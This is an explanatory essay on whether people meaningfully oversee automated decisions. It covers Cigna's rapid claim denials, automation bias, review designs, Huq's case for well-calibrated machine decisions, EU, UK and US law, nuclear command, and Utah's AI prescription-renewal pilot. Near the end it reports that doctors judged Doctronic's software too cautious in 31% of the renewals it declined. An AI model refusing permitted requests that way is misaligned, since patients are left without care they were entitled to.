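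One patient, himself a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, so the number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how many denials were wrong.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine claims, operates only after patients have been treated, and does not use AI. In a court filing, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx is much simpler than a language model. But whether a recommendation comes from a list or a neural network, the value of the doctor's signature depends on what the doctor does before signing.

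Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California, and *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed some of their legal claims and let others continue. Their health plan required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). Three of the six patients could not pursue their complaint about the algorithm, PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that it had denied their insurance claims in some other way. This was an early ruling on whether the allegations could support a lawsuit (Hilton wrongly calls it a summary judgment), so it did not establish what Cigna's doctors had done.

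Arizona has since tightened its rules. A state law in force since July 2026 requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent judgement, according to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by a health software vendor.

### What might make review work?

One remedy is to have people record their own answer before they see the machine's. The mock jurors judged a radiologist who did this less harshly, but they were assessing blame, not accuracy. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports the researchers' view that a second reading takes longer and should "theoretically" reduce automation bias. Recording an answer first could also raise s if people then defend that answer, as the radiologists in the knee MRI study may have done. A more certain benefit is that a hospital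 can calculate c and s for its own staff if it keeps the first answer, the machine's answer and the final one, and compares them with the true diagnoses as these become known.

An office can make reviewers meet errors more often by planting test cases. Airports already insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then tell the screener whether she spotted them. An office could add ten deliberately wrong recommendations to every 1,000, which would double the number of errors a reviewer meets and add only 1% to her work. After 10,000 real recommendations, she would have seen 100 planted ones. If she caught 50, her true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 40% and 60%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the office must make sure nobody acts on them.

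Planting errors may also make people reject more of the machine's decisions, whether right or wrong. Wolfe's later experiments found that people missed tools mainly because they reported seeing one less readily. Short bursts of practice with many tools and immediate feedback reversed this, but someone who reports more tools will usually raise more false alarms too. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises a similar concern about radiologists whose worklists contain an unusually high share of cancers. If planted cases raised the reviewer's c from 50% to 70% and her s from 1% to 1.2%, she would correct seven errors and introduce 12, so the office would still end up with 15 wrong decisions.

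A second person who looks only at her overrides would help her more. In the original example, she makes 15 overrides, of which five are right. If a colleague reads only those 15 cases, confirming 80% of the right overrides and rejecting 80% of the wrong ones, four corrections and two new errors remain. That leaves eight wrong decisions instead of the machine's ten. However, this second check does not catch the errors that the reviewer accepted, and it can entrench a bad tool. *Risk assessment as policy* reports that after a risk tool for American immigration detention stopped recommending release in June 2017, officers disagreed with it only slightly more often, and their supervisors became more likely to overrule decisions to release.

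A cap on workload sets a minimum time per case. At five minutes each, one reviewer can handle 96 cases in an eight-hour day, so an office with 1,000 recommendations a day needs at least 11 reviewers. If it has three, it must hire more, review only some of the cases, or admit that the machine decides the others. The evidence for caps is indirect, since it comes from research on time pressure. More time makes checking possible but does not ensure it. The lawyers who filed invented citations did not check them, although they could have done so in an hour.

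Reviewers could also have to give reasons for agreeing with the machine, not only for disagreeing. Allegheny's screeners needed approval to drop a "mandatory" case but not to investigate it, which made agreement the easier choice. Sánchez supports a proposal that doctors record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, giving a reason other than that the software made it. This might also reduce the fear of blame, because a doctor who disagreed would have a record of her reasoning. It is still only a proposal, and doctors could easily end up pasting in a standard phrase. At one minute each, reasons for the 985 agreements in the example would take more than 16 hours, while reasons for a random 5% of them would take less than one. For the sample to be useful, the reviewer would have to decide each case before learning whether it was included, and then cite a fact from the file that the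 machine's recommendation didn't mention.

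## Why might a person have to decide even if the machine is more accurate?

Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a year. Its officials get 7% of them wrong and software would get 4% wrong, so leaving the decisions to the officials means 300 more mistakes a year. Many people would still want the officials to decide, for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Those reasons have to be strong enough to justify the 300 extra mistakes, and they have to support having a person make each decision, not just be involved somewhere in the process.

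### Answering, listening and explaining

If the office wrongly stops a woman's benefit, a court can question the official who did it, and the official's managers can take disciplinary action. Nobody can question or discipline software. But people can answer for decisions they didn't make. A minister answers for thousands of decisions she never sees, and a hospital can owe compensation for a fault in a machine it didn't build. An office could let software decide and still name somebody who must explain the software's mistakes and pay compensation for them.

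A hearing is harder to separate from the decision. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one person looked into it. That hearing made the decision more accurate, but people also want a hearing when it doesn't change the outcome. A claimant who tells her story to someone with the power to help has taken part in the decision, even if she loses. A chatbot could collect the same facts, perhaps without rushing her. Whether that counts as a hearing depends on whether she wanted the office to have the facts or wanted a person to deal with her directly.

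Reasons for a decision help a claimant find mistakes and appeal, and they put pressure on the office to treat later similar claims the same way. People sometimes explain their decisions poorly because they often use less information than they think. Huq argues that other people's minds are as opaque as software, and that courts manage by questioning people afterwards. He sees no general reason to think machines are harder to understand. A language model can now also write fluent reasons for a refusal, but they may not describe what produced the answer.

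### Values and mercy

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They also think that automated decisions rely so much on countable facts that the decision itself changes. For example, an office that wants to know whether a father is coping might end up counting his missed appointments instead.

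An institution can settle many questions of value in advance, though. In the benefits example at the start, someone had to choose how much delays for honest claimants matter compared with fraud. A parliament can make that choice once, in public, and software can then apply it to every claim. That is arguably more democratic than leaving the choice to hundreds of officials with different views.

Mercy is a better reason to involve a person in each case. Say a claimant misses a deadline by two days because she was arranging her son's funeral. The rule clearly applies to her, so an official who lets her off is showing mercy, not correcting a mistake. The office could add an exception for bereavement, but the next hard case would probably be one nobody had listed.

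Mercy is also unfair to some people, because articulate and likeable people tend to get more of it and some officials grant it more readily than others. An office that values mercy should at least record who receives it.

A compromise is to require more care where a mistake would do more harm. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes that a decision-maker shouldn't assume a rule suits the person it will affect, even if the rule is very accurate. How hard they should look for an exception depends on how much the rule accounts for the individual, how uncertain its answer is and how much harm it could do. A rule that recommends films needs almost no such checking, while one that helps decide who goes to jail needs a great deal. The paper leaves open what it would mean for a rule, rather than a person, to take due care.

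### The same mistake everywhere

The argument from shared errors concerns all the institutions that use a model, so no single office will notice the problem in its own figures. Suppose 10,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to the same three banks. Loan officers at each bank wrongly refuse 15% of them, and their mistakes are independent. A model wrongly refuses only 10%, but all three banks use it.

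| Who decides | Wrongful refusals | People refused by all three banks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate loan officers | 4,500 | 34 |
| One shared model | 3,000 | 1,000 |

The model makes a third fewer mistakes but leaves about 30 times as many people unable to borrow at all. In a related result from 2021, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that competing firms can end up with worse recruits overall if they all adopt the same hiring algorithm, even when it is more accurate than the method each firm would have used alone.

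Real loan officers' mistakes overlap too, especially if they share a prejudice, so the true gap is smaller. Adding a person at each bank won't help much if all three see the same score and follow it. The banks could buy different models, but those also tend to make the same mistakes. In a 2025 study of language models by Elliot Kim and colleagues, when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

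A shared model's developer can fix a fault for everyone at once, but someone has to find the fault first. If every bank uses the same model, nobody learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Huq's case for a better machine

Huq considers four grounds for a general legal right to a human decision: accuracy across the whole population, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the lack of individual attention or reasoned judgement in a machine's decision, and the wider effects on society. He concludes that none of them justifies such a right. He argues that people should instead have a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". This right would cover fair procedure, privacy and equality as well as probabilities that match the facts.

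The 300 extra mistakes in the benefits office show why this is attractive. A right to an official would protect claimants' interest in meeting a person, but more of them would get the wrong answer. Huq mentions a real case from Flint, Michigan, where the city had software that was very good at locating defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people choose, and they found far fewer. Some legal scholars go further than Huq and argue that people should be able to demand the machine when it does better.

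Appeals to a person can also make decisions less accurate. An essay in Psyche gives the example of wealthy parents who object to correct grades and persuade a fallible reviewer to raise them. Suppose software grades 1,000 pupils and gets 40 wrong. A hundred pupils appeal, but only four of them have grades that are too low. If reviewers correct three of those and wrongly raise ten correct grades, the number of wrong grades rises from 40 to 47. The essay therefore argues that reviews should examine how well the tool works overall.

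But good overall figures may not much comfort a pupil who got the wrong grade. She also can't check the calibration herself, so the right Huq proposes depends on courts or regulators with the skill and data to check it.

Huq makes two large exceptions to his argument. He would keep machines out of decisions where the institution has no good way to measure what it cares about, such as judging employees when their performance can't be measured well, and out of ethical or morally charged judgements. His argument is therefore persuasive for deciding whether someone has paid enough contributions to qualify for a pension, but it doesn't support automating decisions about whether to show mercy.

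### When oversight protects the software

Most governments have chosen to use a machine with a person overseeing it. Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that people cannot do the checking that the policies assume, and that the promise of a check makes it easier to adopt tools that nobody should use.

When Eric Loomis was sentenced in Wisconsin, the judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Loomis could not examine how the company calculated it. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed courts to use such scores as long as they were not the deciding factor. The court accepted the tool because a judge still made the decision, although the judge's involvement did not improve the tool.

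In 2020 Detroit's police chief said that the department's facial recognition software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if used on its own, but the department kept using it on the grounds that people checked the matches. Earlier that year, after a wrong match, its officers had arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed.

Green wants agencies to show in advance that a tool is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then to get public approval. This does not mean software should decide alone. If a tool is acceptable only because a person will catch its mistakes, the agency should have evidence that the person does. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, raises the same worry about recent American policy, in which human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard.

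A person in this position can also take the blame for a system she doesn't control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares her to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of an Air France airliner in the Atlantic in 2009.

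A newspaper column reproduced on Memex applies it to the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

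Vasquez was partly to blame because she was looking at her phone. But Uber had given her a job that was almost entirely monitoring, which Fitts's group thought people did badly, and blaming only her would leave the next driver with the same job.

It is fairer to hold people responsible for what they controlled, but working out who had control requires good records. Knight points out that most health insurers can show that someone looked at a denial, but far fewer can reproduce the data, rules and recommendation that the reviewer had at the time. Without those records, nobody can tell whether the reviewer overlooked something or never had it.

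### European and British law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Since the SCHUFA judgment, producing a score can itself count as the decision.

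The word "solely" in Article 22 is hard to interpret. People choose a model's design and training data, so *A Right to a Human Decision* argues that no machine decision is free of human involvement. On this reading, Article 22 must require a person to step in after the software has finished with a particular case. It remains unclear whether that person has to reconsider the merits or only check that the process ran properly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company can use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

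The EU's AI Act takes another approach and puts duties on "high-risk" systems. Its list includes software for triaging emergency patients, deciding who qualifies for public benefits and assessing asylum applications. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for an assessment that people make. However, a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates things like their behaviour, health or reliability.

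Software that sorts asylum files by language could therefore be exempt, but software that scores each applicant's credibility could not. Interview summaries are harder to classify, because a developer might call them preparatory, but a summary that omits the bribe can change the official's decision.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The duty is mainly to make intervention possible, and it does not generally require a person to decide every case.

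None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, they now start on 2 August 2028.

Britain has moved away from the EU's starting point. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations can generally make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so quickly clicking to approve it shouldn't be enough to avoid the safeguards. The British approach saves officials'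 time on cases that nobody disputes, but it gives little protection to people who don't know how to complain.

### Laws about refusals

In health insurance, several American states limit the role of software in refusing care. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas went further in September 2025 and banned the use of automated systems to make such a refusal, even in part. Arizona's law, described earlier, lets software recommend a denial, but the medical director may not rely solely on that recommendation.

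These laws still let software approve claims. That makes sense if a wrong refusal can deny a patient treatment while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. It also lets doctors spend their time on the cases where delay or error does the most harm. California's ban on firing workers by AI alone, from September 2026, similarly requires a person to be involved when an employer's decision would take something away from a worker.

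The weakness of a rule about who decides is that it doesn't set how long that person spends on each decision. Cigna's doctors signed the denials themselves, but spent 1.2 seconds on each. Arizona's requirement for individual review addresses this most directly, though a regulator would still need records to show whether the review happened.

### Nuclear and autonomous weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and has no system of inspection. The following month the US Congress passed a defence act that adopted a similar policy, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

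We can hardly test whether a machine would be more accurate at detecting a nuclear attack, because there is no large set of past attacks to learn from and one false alarm could kill millions of people. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. One case can't show that people are better at this than software. But even perfect warning software would only establish that an attack was under way. Whether to kill millions of people in reply is a moral choice, and Huq would also keep choices of that kind from machines.

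Human control of that choice may still be limited. A president might have only minutes to decide, and would depend on software that had already sorted the sensor data and described the threat. The agreement covers only the last step, so both countries can still automate much of what leads up to it.

For conventional weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. A commander may therefore exercise judgement by choosing when and where to switch a weapon on. The directive also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. Some systems are exempt, including ones that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks.

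A simple distinction between autonomous weapons and human control is misleading. The Straits Times notes that AI can shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it from hours to seconds, which leaves little control even to a person who formally makes the final decision. The newspaper also notes that this distinction was one source of a dispute between Anthropic, an American AI company, and the US government.

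### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah, by contrast, has given software legal permission to make a medical decision. In January 2026 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, an AI company, to let its system renew prescriptions. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a patient confirms that she is in Utah, picks one of about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4. The software can renew only what a doctor or other licensed professional has already prescribed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rules out new prescriptions, changes of treatment, and controlled or addictive drugs.

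The state planned to reduce human review in phases. At first, Doctronic's doctors approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. This phase covers the first 250 requests in each group of medicines, although Healthesystems says it covers the first 250 patients overall. The doctors review the next 1,000 after the renewals have gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they review only a sample and the cases the software refers to them.

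Someone is still accountable for the software's decisions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system, and injured patients keep their right to sue. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard as a doctor. However, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract.

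The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called on the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The American College of Physicians also objected, arguing that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. This argument is partly about accuracy, but also about hearing the patient, since a doctor may learn something the questionnaire didn't ask about.

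The early results look good but show less than the headline figures suggest. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months. The first doctor to review these recommendations agreed 91% of the time. In the rest, the first doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

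The method behind the 97% favors the software, because a second doctor looked only at renewals that the first had questioned. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor questioned nine and the second cleared six of those. A second doctor might have questioned some of the other 91. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has since begun an independent review. When the software declined to renew, doctors thought it too cautious 31% of the time.

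About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefits. An outside team hired to attack the system had found weaknesses, which the state thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. Seven months in, the software had legal permission to decide renewals alone, but doctors were still approving every one.

Nonalgorithmic cites figures Doctronic gave the state showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made from January to September. Even if none of those patients came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about one in 200. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would require roughly 30,000 renewals without a serious incident. At the pilot's pace so far, that would take more than 37 years.

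Utah is expanding the approach anyway. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more agreements, announced in October, for a second refill service, acne prescriptions and exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. All three begin with human review. Doctronic's 12-month agreement ends in January 2027 unless the state renews it.
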